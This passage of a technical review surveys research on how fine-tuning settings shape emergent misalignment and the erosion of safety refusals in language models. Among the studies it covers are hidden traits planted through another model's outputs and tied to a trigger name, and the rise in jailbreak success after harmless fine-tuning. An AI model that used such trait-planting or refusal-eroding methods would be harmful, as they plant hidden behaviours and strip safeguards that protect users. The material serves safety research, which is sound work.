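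Another commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that a model could treat doubtful ones as medical. That would remove most of the extra loss without leading the model to say it would like to have Hitler to dinner. The objection is reasonable but doesn't refute the hedging argument, because even a tiny difference in loss can steer training over many steps. If the argument is right, a narrowly trained model's confidence in bad advice should fall as questions look less medical. Testing this would help settle the disagreement, and the commenter who proposed the argument called it a hypothesis in need of that test.

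### Task or cue: the German example

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) worked out a similar argument mathematically in *Homeopathic Learning*. In their main example, a harmless one, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contain no German, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits from unrelated text, provided both started from the same weights.

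A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists to the training data, which the model had written for other users without the instruction to use German. The fine-tuned model then answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Training for the same number of steps on only the original 5,000 lists produced no German, so the extra steps did not explain the change.

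In those 5,000 lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German. The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is a ridge regression, which fits the data while penalizing large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i \left(y_i - \beta_{\text{task}}u_i - \beta_{\text{name}}v_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\beta_{\text{task}}^2+\beta_{\text{name}}^2\right)$$

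Here $y_i$ is how much of the trait example $i$ carries, $u_i$ is the strength of the task feature, and $v_i$ is the strength of the name. On Michael's lists, $u_i = \varphi$ and $v_i = s$. On the other lists, $v_i = 0$. A name is a small part of a prompt, so they assume that $s$ is much smaller than $\varphi$. Producing the same effect through the name then takes a larger coefficient, which incurs a larger penalty.

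With $a = \lambda/\varphi^2$ and $c = \lambda/s^2$, the fraction of the trait that the regression assigns to the name is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of Michael's lists, $n_c$ is the number of clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the name. Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With 5,000 of Michael's lists and nothing else, $L = 1/(1+0.3+30)$, or about 0.03. The task gets 96% of the trait, and since ordinary chat doesn't involve continuing number sequences, the German never shows. With 100,000 clean lists, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and $L$ rises to 0.76. Blaming the task would now mean a wrong prediction on every clean list, so the fit shifts to the name. The closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% is a coincidence, because the constants are only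 illustrative and $L$ is not a response rate.

Together, the regression and the medical experiments show that a preference for small changes does not always favour broad solutions. With bad medical advice, the feature that the model can use with the smallest change seems to be a general one that is active in every conversation, so the harm spreads. With number lists, that feature is the task itself, and the trait stays hidden outside it. Which happens depends on what the starting model represents strongly.

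Measurements inside the network fit this account. At a late layer, the instruction to answer in German shifted the original model's activity by 736 units. Mentioning Michael in the prompt shifted the activity of the model trained on the mixture by 600 units in the German direction. In a model trained only on 100,000 of Michael's lists, the shift was 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to change its answers. These figures come from one model of each kind.

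Other results do not fit the formula. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to speak German from 50,000 or more of Michael's lists without any clean data, although the regression predicts that $L$ stays near zero regardless of the number of lists. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher instead of a German-speaking one, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples produced a misalignment rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each produced only 26%. With the illustrative constants, the formula predicts that $L$ would rise from 0.75 to 0.98.

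The German runs used no weight decay, so the penalty is not a literal part of the training either. Something else must have kept the weights close to their starting point, presumably the small steps and the limited length of the run. In linear regression, gradient descent stopped after $t$ steps at learning rate $\alpha$ behaves much like ridge regression with a penalty of about $1/(\alpha t)$. If something similar holds for language models, the learning rate and the number of steps help determine which feature the trait becomes tied to.

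The optimizer seems to matter as well. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it with plain SGD, it never answered Michael in German at any of three learning rates. With AdamW, its highest rates of doing so were between 88% and 98%. AdamW moves weights with small gradients about as far as the rest, which may help the model learn a weak cue such as a name. But Clarke and colleagues could not rule out that the SGD runs were trained too little.

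### Explanation or description?

One commenter on the post by Soligo's team thought that comparing "be misaligned" with "if medical, be misaligned" assumes what needs explaining, which is why a single direction in the model covers both bad medical advice and bad political opinions. The team agreed that this was an open question. A natural guess is that the pre-training text contains many characters who are bad in several ways and few who are bad only about medicine, but nobody on the team had run a pre-training experiment to check. The team also acknowledged that their measures of efficiency and stability lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they had not validated them for prediction. Efficiency and stability therefore describe the broad solution more than they explain it. They would explain more if someone could compute them before training and use them to forecast which datasets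 will teach behaviour that spreads beyond their topic.

The comparison also puts the narrow solution at a disadvantage. The team found it by adding a penalty to the objective, and there is no reason to expect an extra term to improve the loss on the original data. A narrow solution found some other way might reach a lower loss. The return to the broad solution after the team removed the penalty is harder to dismiss, because it shows that ordinary training can leave the narrow solution they found.

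It is also unclear whether there is one broad solution or several. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from models trained on different datasets, and these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Li and colleagues got 0.77 between medical and financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%. So the measurements on medical advice may not apply to a model trained on code.

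The evidence is thinnest for full fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues produced broad misalignment that way, but the post's efficiency and stability results are for steering vectors and single-layer adapters. An author added in the comments that adapters on all layers gave similar results. The choice of layer made some difference, since adapters on layers 29 to 31 could learn a narrow solution, though it gave little bad advice. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues saw the effect at every LoRA rank from 1 to 64 and with full fine-tuning, so it is not an artefact of LoRA. However, six of nine fully fine-tuned models later stopped answering in German altogether, while none of nine LoRA models did. The learning rates differed by a factor of five, so this comparison doesn't show whether the method or the learning rate caused the difference.

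Another open question is whether the weights could move from the narrow solution to the broad one without the loss rising. If they could, the two solutions would be parts of one valley, and a small change in settings might be enough to end up in either. When a reader asked about such a path, an author replied only that plots might follow. In the experiment without the penalty, ordinary training moved the weights from the narrow solution to the broad one. Small gradient steps rarely climb a high barrier, so there was probably none on that route. There could still be one on the straight line between the two solutions, which is the path that matters for mixing their weights.

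### What this means for fine-tuning in practice

A developer who minimizes the ordinary loss from the usual starting point will tend to get whichever solution needs the smallest change, and with harmful advice that is often the broad one. Different training settings can produce a different result from the same data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to try to tie the bad behaviour to that prompt. This largely worked at a learning rate of 0.00001. The models gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time with the prompt and 11.3% without it, compared with 54.0% for models trained without the prompt. The prompt gave no such protection in runs at a learning rate of 0.0008, but those runs also differed in LoRA rank, batch size and weight decay, so the learning rate may not have been the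 cause.

Of the methods here, only the KL penalty reliably produced a narrow model that had still learned its task. It needs data from outside the training domain, and the developer has to choose which domains to cover. It also takes extra computation, because each step compares the model with the original on that data. A developer who uses it should scale up the fine-tuned weights afterwards and test again, since a penalty that is too weak can hide the broad behaviour without removing it. The developer should also test prompts that resemble the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues often found misalignment there in models that looked repaired.

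The penalty would also hold back good generalization, such as when training on careful medical answers makes a model more careful about law. Changing only the learning rate schedule would not require extra data, but none of the 29 schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* had the same effect as the penalty.

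## Choosing the learning rate and batch size

Developers usually set the learning rate and batch size first. The learning rate probably affects what a model forgets more than any other ordinary setting. Most of the evidence concerns the loss of refusals and general abilities after training on harmless data. The main sweeps did not test for emergent misalignment.

### Tuning the settings on harmless data

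Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that other researchers had blamed on fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned chat models on Dolly and Alpaca and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each step, which has nearly the same effect as a larger batch.

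The Llama-2-7B-Chat experiments used learning rates of $1\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256, and gradient accumulation over 1 to 20 batches, and ran for up to 10 epochs. The Llama-3.2-1B experiments used much lower learning rates, from $2\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, and batch sizes of 16 and 32.

Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 15.96% of 520 harmful requests after training on Dolly with default settings taken from Qi, Zeng and colleagues, including a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The best settings reduced compliance to 4.62% and raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10 by GPT-4o, from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, tuning the settings reduced compliance from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

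The improvement on Dolly is about six standard errors, too large to come from picking the luckiest of a few dozen runs, though that calculation leaves out variation between training seeds. The percentages come from keyword matching, but scores from a GPT-4o judge also improved, from an average of 1.594 to 1.338 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

Tuning also helped two other model families, though it had some drawbacks. The table gives results after training on Dolly, with the default settings first and the tuned settings second.

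| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with jailbreak prompts | Handled harmless prompts well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.96% → 4.62% | 57.50% → 48.85% | 80.48% → 74.76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46% → 13.27% | 83.10% → 66.70% | 88.57% → 80.00% |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 49.04% → 18.27% | 79.95% → 65.65% | 82.86% → 77.62% |

All three tuned models did worse on harmless prompts, so part of the gain may come from general caution. Jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, still worked about half the time or more.

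The choice of data mattered even more than the settings. Attack success was 0% when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and 0.19% with 50,000 examples.

### Why smaller steps might preserve safety

Kim and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a safety basin, a region around the aligned model's weights in which the model stays safe. A high learning rate makes each step long and a small batch makes its direction noisy, so together they can move the weights out of the basin. Across their runs, models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher attack success rates.

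The sweep doesn't show that large batches help in their own right. Suppose a developer trains with plain SGD on $N$ examples for $E$ epochs at batch size $B$, which takes $T = NE/B$ steps. If the average gradient is $g$ and each example adds independent noise of size $\sigma$, the gradient moves the weights by $\alpha g T$. The noise partly cancels and adds a random displacement of about $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{T/B}$. Substituting for $T$ gives

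$$\text{gradient: } \frac{\alpha g NE}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } \frac{\alpha\sigma\sqrt{NE}}{B}$$

Both are proportional to $\alpha/B$, so in this simple model, multiplying the batch size by 16 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 16.

AdamW changes the exact proportions, but a larger batch still means fewer steps per epoch. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one epoch at a batch size of 16 takes about 900 steps, while five epochs at a batch size of 256 take about 280. At the same learning rate, the large-batch model can move less than a third as far in five epochs as the small-batch model can in one.

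Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found no general advantage in large batches. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs at seven learning rates and three batch sizes. Below the learning rate at which forgetting became severe, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat 32 and 64 on the new task without causing more forgetting. A small batch with a low learning rate therefore seems a better starting point than a large batch with a high one.

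Distance from the starting weights also predicts safety loss and forgetting less well than the basin picture suggests. When Kim and colleagues added a penalty on large weight changes, attack success fell only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and did not fall on Alpaca, while MT-Bench scores dropped on both. Joshi and colleagues used three measures of how far the weights had moved and saw no noticeable difference between runs with and without catastrophic forgetting. The direction of the change probably matters too, and a high learning rate may cause both large weight changes and a loss of safety without one causing the other.

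Kim and colleagues also tried LoRA and gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA lowered the attack success rate to 3.72% and clipping lowered it to 9.62%. With either method, the model handled only 73.33% of harmless prompts well, slightly fewer than with tuned full fine-tuning. Using a moving average of the weights avoided nearly all of that drop.

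### Whether a low learning rate only means less learning

The lowest learning rate in the sweep on Llama-3.2-1B was $2\times10^{-8}$. At that rate, five epochs on Dolly with a batch size of 16 could move a weight by only about 0.0001, so the model may stay safe only because it has hardly changed. Kim and colleagues tried to rule this out by training for more epochs at lower rates. Attack success stayed high over many epochs at $5\times10^{-5}$. With a lower learning rate, they report that it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, with an MT-Bench score of 3.9, similar to or better than before.

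The MT-Bench result is only a partial answer because the benchmark measures general conversation, which the chat model could already manage before training on Dolly. A model that learned little from Dolly could therefore still score well. Accuracy on a new task is a better check, and Joshi and colleagues used it to compare pairs of runs, each trained for two epochs and averaged over three seeds. The figures are changes in percentage points.

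| Model and new task | Learning rate, batch size | New task | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | $1\times10^{-5}$, 16 | +25.08 | −1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | $5\times10^{-5}$, 64 | +26.11 | −10.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | $1\times10^{-5}$, 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | $5\times10^{-5}$, 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
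| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | $5\times10^{-6}$, 32 | +18.16 | −1.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | $5\times10^{-5}$, 128 | +22.56 | −25.92 |

On general knowledge, the run with the lower rate learned more and forgot nothing on average, so learning less cannot explain why it retained more. In the other two pairs, the higher rate added some skill but caused much more forgetting. The averages for Llama include tests of refusals and resistance to jailbreaks.

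When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions at low learning rates, a third epoch improved the model slightly, but it still fell short of the best two-epoch runs at higher rates. A low learning rate protects a model from much needless damage, but a developer may have to give up the last few points of task performance.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of constant learning rates. At any given training loss, the runs with higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original model's.

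Rofin and colleagues' explanation is that the representations shift in proportion to the length of a step, while each further increase in length reduces the loss by less. Suppose a step of length $s$ shifts the representations by $s$ and reduces the loss by $s - s^2/2$. A step of length 1 reduces the loss by 0.5, or 2 units of shift per unit of loss reduction. A step of length 0.2 reduces it by 0.18, or about 1.1 units of shift per unit of loss reduction. A run with short steps can therefore reach the same loss with little more than half the shift. They did not measure safety, and refusals might respond differently from general abilities.

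### Is some loss of safety unavoidable?

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyse two ways of protecting safety. A developer can mix safety examples into the training data and multiply their loss by a coefficient $\lambda$, or keep the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the aligned model's weights, $\theta_s$.

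For the first method, they define the capability gap $G_f$ as the amount by which the model's loss on the new task exceeds the lowest possible loss, and prove that

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both datasets}} \hat D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat D(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in the safety data, and the KL term measures how much the two datasets' answers to it differ. The bound grows when the datasets share many prompts but pair them with different answers. If they share no prompts, or have the same answers for every shared one, the bound is zero and safety training need not reduce task skill. The corresponding bound for safety improves as $\lambda$ grows and as the developer's safety data become more similar to the original safety data.

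Using a low learning rate for a short run is an informal version of the second method. Chen and colleagues prove that the safety gap $G_s$, defined in the same way on the original safety data, satisfies

$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_s) + L_s\,\varepsilon$$

where $L_s$ is how steeply the safety loss can change near the aligned weights. Their assumptions also imply that the best model within the limit reduces the task loss by at least

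$$\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert - \tfrac12 L_f\,\varepsilon^2 \qquad \text{for } \varepsilon \le \lVert g\rVert/L_f$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned weights and $L_f$ limits how sharply that loss curves. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee of safety and a weaker guarantee of learning.

These upper bounds limit how much safety or skill a model can lose, but do not prove that it must lose any. The experiments' measure of safety also differs from what developers usually mean by the term. Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, treated those general instructions as the alignment data, and measured the loss on them instead of counting refusals. Consistent with the theory, training on code changes, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, left a smaller capability gap than training on Alpaca. Keeping the weights close to their starting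 point preserved the original behaviour but held back learning more than mixing in Orca examples did.

The findings of Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues are more compatible than they appear. Chen and colleagues study the best solution to a constrained problem, while Kim and colleagues show that ordinary runs fall well short of the best result. They still disagree about how much safety loss remains once the settings are good. Kim and colleagues think careful optimization can largely avoid it, while Chen and colleagues regard a trade-off as fundamental.

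Joshi and colleagues' results fall between these positions. They chose settings that maximized the sum of accuracy on the new task and average accuracy on nine kinds of ability the model already had, two of them related to safety. Even so, the larger Qwen2.5-14B became less robust to jailbreaks. Its jailbreak score fell from 32.81% to 24.90% after chemistry training, 26.59% after tool training and 15.16% after training on bar exam questions. Its score on ordinary harmful prompts fell less, from 79.83% to between 73.45% and 78.18%.

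The bar exam also produced the clearest trade-off on Qwen2.5-7B. Joshi and colleagues gained 23.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning when they accepted an average loss of 9.9 points elsewhere, but only 7.3 points when they capped that loss at 3. A method in which the model learns from its own answers gained 18.5 points under the same cap. Ordinary fine-tuning showed the trade-off at every setting they tried, but the training data did not make it unavoidable.

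### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on newer models

Fine-tuning on a small, harmless dataset can still undo refusals in models newer than Llama-2. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs with a batch size of 20, a total of 25 steps. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They trace the increase to the last layers, where the model turns its detection of a harmful request into a refusal.

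One study fine-tuned a model at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the highest that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and did not test a lower one. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.64% to 55.01%. A drop this large after only 25 steps suggests that the rate was too high. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the same training raised attack success from 7.27% to 63.6% while MMLU fell by less than five points, so a developer who measured only general knowledge could miss most of the damage.

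Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with LoRA had an attack success rate of 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, although its MMLU score was still 65.30%. A setting that appears safe in a short trial run may therefore be unsafe in a longer one.

A lower learning rate does not always help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports on training that was meant to make models resist jailbreaks but made them more vulnerable. Learning rates from $2\times10^{-4}$ down to $1\times10^{-5}$ gave no overall improvement in safety, and full fine-tuning at $2\times10^{-5}$ also made jailbreaks more successful. If the training answers themselves teach unsafe behaviour, a lower rate may only make the model learn it more slowly.

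Learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are not directly comparable. LoRA implementations usually multiply the added matrices by $a/r$, where $a$ is a scaling setting and $r$ is the rank, so a rough effective step size is $a\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the Qwen3-8B sweep in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026), the five best runs beat the original model on every test, new and old. All five had an effective step size of $1.25\times10^{-5}$ or $2.5\times10^{-5}$. The same formula gives $4\times10^{-4}$ for Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, which is at least 16 times higher.

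A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning also requires tuning each one separately. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), tuning the learning rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.88 points on a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. This changed the result of the comparison with full fine-tuning from inconclusive to equivalent.

### Running a sweep

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, recommend choosing settings by performance on the trained task before comparing safety. But in the chemistry experiment by Joshi and colleagues, choosing the highest task score gained 2.2 points over the balanced choice and lost another 7.1 points of earlier ability. It makes more sense to set a minimum level of task skill and pick the safest run that reaches it.

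Joshi and colleagues offer a cheap search that a developer can adapt for this purpose:

1. Test the original model on the new task and on a few earlier abilities. In their experiments, general knowledge, mathematics and responses to harmful prompts led to the same choice of settings as all nine abilities.
2. Fix the number of epochs, start with a batch size of 16 and list the candidate learning rates. For full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, they used seven rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $1\times10^{-4}$.
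3. Train at the middle rate, $3\times10^{-5}$. If earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points on average, try a lower rate next, and otherwise a higher one. Keep halving the range until no candidates remain, which takes three runs.
4. Take the best run so far and repeat it with the next larger batch size. If the result improves, search the learning rates again at that size.
5. Repeat the winner and its closest rival with new seeds and fresh test prompts.

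This search needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for two of the three tasks, and on the third its combined score was 2.72 points below the best. A developer who cares about safety should also set a separate limit for it in the third step, because the score on harmful prompts could drop 18 points while lowering an average of nine abilities by only 2.

The search has to be repeated for each model and task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) finds that the severity and pattern of forgetting depend on the combination of model and task, and its sweeps do not establish a universally safe learning rate. Some runs damaged earlier abilities without improving the new task, which is a clear sign that the rate is too high.

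Another warning sign is a sharp drop on tests in which the model has to write its own answer. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on those tests but by only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice and similar tests. The damage did not show in the training loss, but it began early, so a check partway through the first epoch can avoid a wasted full run.

It is worth reading the model's replies as well as scoring them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with a single letter. An automated judge called many of those replies unsafe, but the models had actually lost the ability to respond sensibly. A model can overfit to a format like this even at a moderate learning rate, so it helps to check the data as well as the settings.

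Reply length can help in choosing a learning rate for models that reason at length before answering. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked mathematics solutions. Replies grew longer early in training and then shortened as performance recovered, which was normal. When the researchers held the learning rate at $1\times10^{-4}$ for 16 epochs, replies began to lengthen again and scores fell broadly, even in mathematics. With a peak rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ that decayed over the same number of epochs, scores on most tests held steady or kept improving. A rate can also be too low. After one epoch, a smaller rate made the gains in mathematics carry over less well to other subjects.

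## Choosing a learning rate schedule, and whether restarts help

The learning rate a developer chooses is usually a peak. Under most schedules, the actual rate climbs to that peak early in the run and then falls towards zero. Two runs with the same peak but different schedules can move the weights by different amounts and at different times. Some researchers have hoped that the right schedule, especially one with restarts, could lead training to a better solution. The most direct test on emergent misalignment found no such benefit, but it was narrow.

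### The common schedules

In the AdamW formula, the rate at step $t$ is the peak rate $\alpha$ times a multiplier $\eta_t$. For a run of $T$ steps that begins with $T_w$ steps of warmup, the usual choices are:

- Linear warmup raises the rate steadily from zero, with $\eta_t = t/T_w$. Any of the other schedules can follow it.
- Linear decay lowers the rate steadily to zero, with $\eta_t = (T-t)/(T-T_w)$.
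- Cosine decay falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, with $\eta_t = \tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)$.
- Warmup-stable-decay keeps $\eta_t$ at 1 for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, typically over the last 10 to 20% of steps.
- Cosine with restarts repeats the cosine decay, with $\eta_t = \tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi T_{cur}}{T_i}\right)$. Here $T_{cur}$ is the number of steps since the last restart and $T_i$ is the length of the current cycle. Each restart raises the rate but keeps the weights.
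- Cyclic rates rise and fall in straight lines between a low and a high value. In the "triangular" version all cycles have the same height. In "triangular2" each cycle is half as high as the one before, and in "exp range" the height shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes cosine decay as standard for fine-tuning and recommends a warmup of 3 to 10% of the run, or typically 50 to 200 steps. These two rules can conflict in short runs. For Schreiber and Goldstein's 43-step run, the percentage rule would give one to four steps of warmup, while even the minimum of 50 steps would be longer than the run.

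Warmup is useful because Adam starts with no history. At the first step, both of its running averages contain a single gradient, so after bias correction Adam multiplies the learning rate by $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, which is 1 or −1. Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by almost the full learning rate, in a direction that depends on one batch. Warmup keeps these early steps small.

### How far a schedule can move the weights

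Since Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate at each step, adding up the rates gives a rough limit on how far the weight can travel in a whole run, leaving out weight decay:

$$|\theta_T-\theta_0| \lesssim \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

*Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimizer, gives a looser limit on the step size for a weight whose gradient has long been zero. With the usual settings, a sudden gradient can move such a weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate in one step.

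A learning rate that decays linearly from $7.5\times10^{-5}$ to zero has the same sum over a run as a constant rate of $3.75\times10^{-5}$. Over 300 steps, either would let a weight move about 0.011. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tests a way of preventing emergent misalignment, uses this decay for its single-epoch runs and the constant rate for its longer runs, so that updates in the first epoch are roughly comparable in size.

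The table compares schedules with the same peak and no warmup, assuming the rate falls to zero at the end of each decay or cycle.

| Schedule | Average rate, as a share of the peak | Share of the sum in the first half of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 50% |
| Linear decay | 50% | 75% |
| Cosine decay | 50% | 82% |
| Stable, then linear decay over the last 20% | 90% | 56% |
| Cosine with four equal cycles | 50% | 50% |
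| Triangular2 with four cycles | 23% | 80% |

Switching from cosine decay to a mostly stable schedule at the same peak therefore allows 80% more movement. If the model then forgets more, the cause may be the extra movement rather than the schedule's shape. The same confound affects the long runs by Ren and colleagues, who compared a constant rate of $1\times10^{-4}$ with a decaying rate that peaked at $5\times10^{-5}$. If the decaying rate fell to zero, its sum over the run was only about a quarter of the constant rate's, so its better results may have come from smaller steps overall.

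If the learning rate decays to zero on a linear or cosine schedule after warmup, the length of the warmup doesn't change the sum of the learning rates over the run, because the rate averages half its peak in both phases. It only changes how that sum is spread over the steps. In a 300-step cosine run, about 49% of the sum falls in the first 80 steps with 5 steps of warmup, compared with 27% with 80 steps of warmup.

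The sum of the learning rates over a run limits how far the weights can move, but it does not predict the actual distance. Steps in opposite directions cancel, and Adam takes shorter steps when its gradients become inconsistent, as they often do near a minimum. Comparing schedules with the same sum is still fairer than comparing schedules with the same peak learning rate.

### Why researchers expected schedules to matter

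Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, proposed restarts mainly to have a good model available at any point in training. People often describe restarts as a way to escape one minimum and reach another. The paper mentioned that restarts can help with functions that have many minima, but explicitly did not claim to have observed this effect.

Their results support the more modest purpose. They trained image classifiers for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images. Schedules with restarts reached good error rates two to four times faster than the usual stepwise schedule. But on CIFAR-10, their standard network had its lowest error, 3.86%, with a single cosine decay and no restart, compared with 4.03% for the best restart schedule. On CIFAR-100, that same restart schedule did better than the single decay, with an error of 19.58% compared with 19.98%.

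There is better evidence that restarts produce different models. Loshchilov and Hutter saved a model at the end of each of three cycles and averaged the models' predictions, which cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.03% to 3.51%. Averaging the predictions of models from three consecutive epochs did not help, so the models from separate cycles must have made different mistakes. However, the last model from a run with restarts is not reliably better than one trained normally. In *Snapshot Ensembles* (2017), which popularized this kind of averaging, it was no better in about half the cases.

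Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, trained an image network with restarts and measured the training loss along straight lines between the models it had reached just before different restarts. On two of the three lines, the loss was much higher in the middle than at either end. They found no such barrier in a run without restarts. But neither of the two models they examined more closely was strictly at a minimum, and the two did not appear to lie in separate basins. They concluded that describing restarts as "escaping local minima" might be an oversimplification.

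The other main argument is about the order in which a network learns. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images that a network could memorize to identify the class. About 64% of the training images had both a picture and a patch, 20% only a picture and 16% only a patch. With a low initial rate, the network memorized the patches almost at once. After that, the images with patches produced little error, so the network learned about the pictures mainly from the 20% that had no patch. Its accuracy on clean images was 70%, compared with about 83% for a low-rate network trained on the full dataset without patches. With a high initial rate, the network did not memorize the patches until the rate dropped.

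Li, Wei and Ma proved that a simplified two-layer network generalizes better when trained with a high learning rate followed by a low one than with a low rate throughout. The noise in the large steps stops the network from memorizing the patch-like pattern in the data, so it has time to learn the other pattern from more of the data.

Later work supports part of this account. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found across many image datasets that high learning rates made classifiers rely less on shortcuts, such as the colour of a digit instead of its shape. However, *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues, 2024) found that only a narrow range of initial rates, slightly above the point at which training stops converging, gave the best results when training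 then continued at a low rate.

This probably does not carry over to emergent misalignment. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because a network trained at a high learning rate makes confident mistakes on them. Such examples made up 2.5% or 10% of the training data in their main experiments. A dataset of only risky financial advice has none, because every answer fits both "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about money". A schedule might have more effect on mixed data, such as risky financial advice combined with good advice on other subjects.

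It is also unclear whether the narrow or the broad solution corresponds to the shortcut, so a real effect could increase or decrease reliance on it. Most of these classifiers learned from scratch, so they had no earlier training that a high learning rate could damage.

### The test of 29 schedules

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether a schedule can lead to a less harmful solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules. One group of schedules used cosine decay, with or without restarts, and 5, 30 or 80 warmup steps in a run of about 300 steps. The other used the three kinds of cyclic rate, with 5 warmup steps.

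To compare the runs, Zhang and colleagues used the largest-gap test described earlier. They call the result the Max Score Difference:

$$D = \max_{A,B:\ L_A<L_B}\,(S_A-S_B)$$

where $L$ is a run's final loss on the training data and $S$ is its average score for alignment or harmlessness, out of 100. If $D$ is large, one schedule may have reached a solution that fits the risky advice better and does less harm elsewhere.

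$D$ looked large with only 24 questions. The table shows how $D$ changed as they added questions from a benchmark of harmful prompts, sampling 100 answers to each question.

| Number of questions | $D$ for alignment | $D$ for harmlessness | Correlation of loss with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.43 | 15.72 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 9.08 | 9.55 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.09 | 4.92 | 0.68 |
| 320 | 1.49 | 2.14 | 0.84 |

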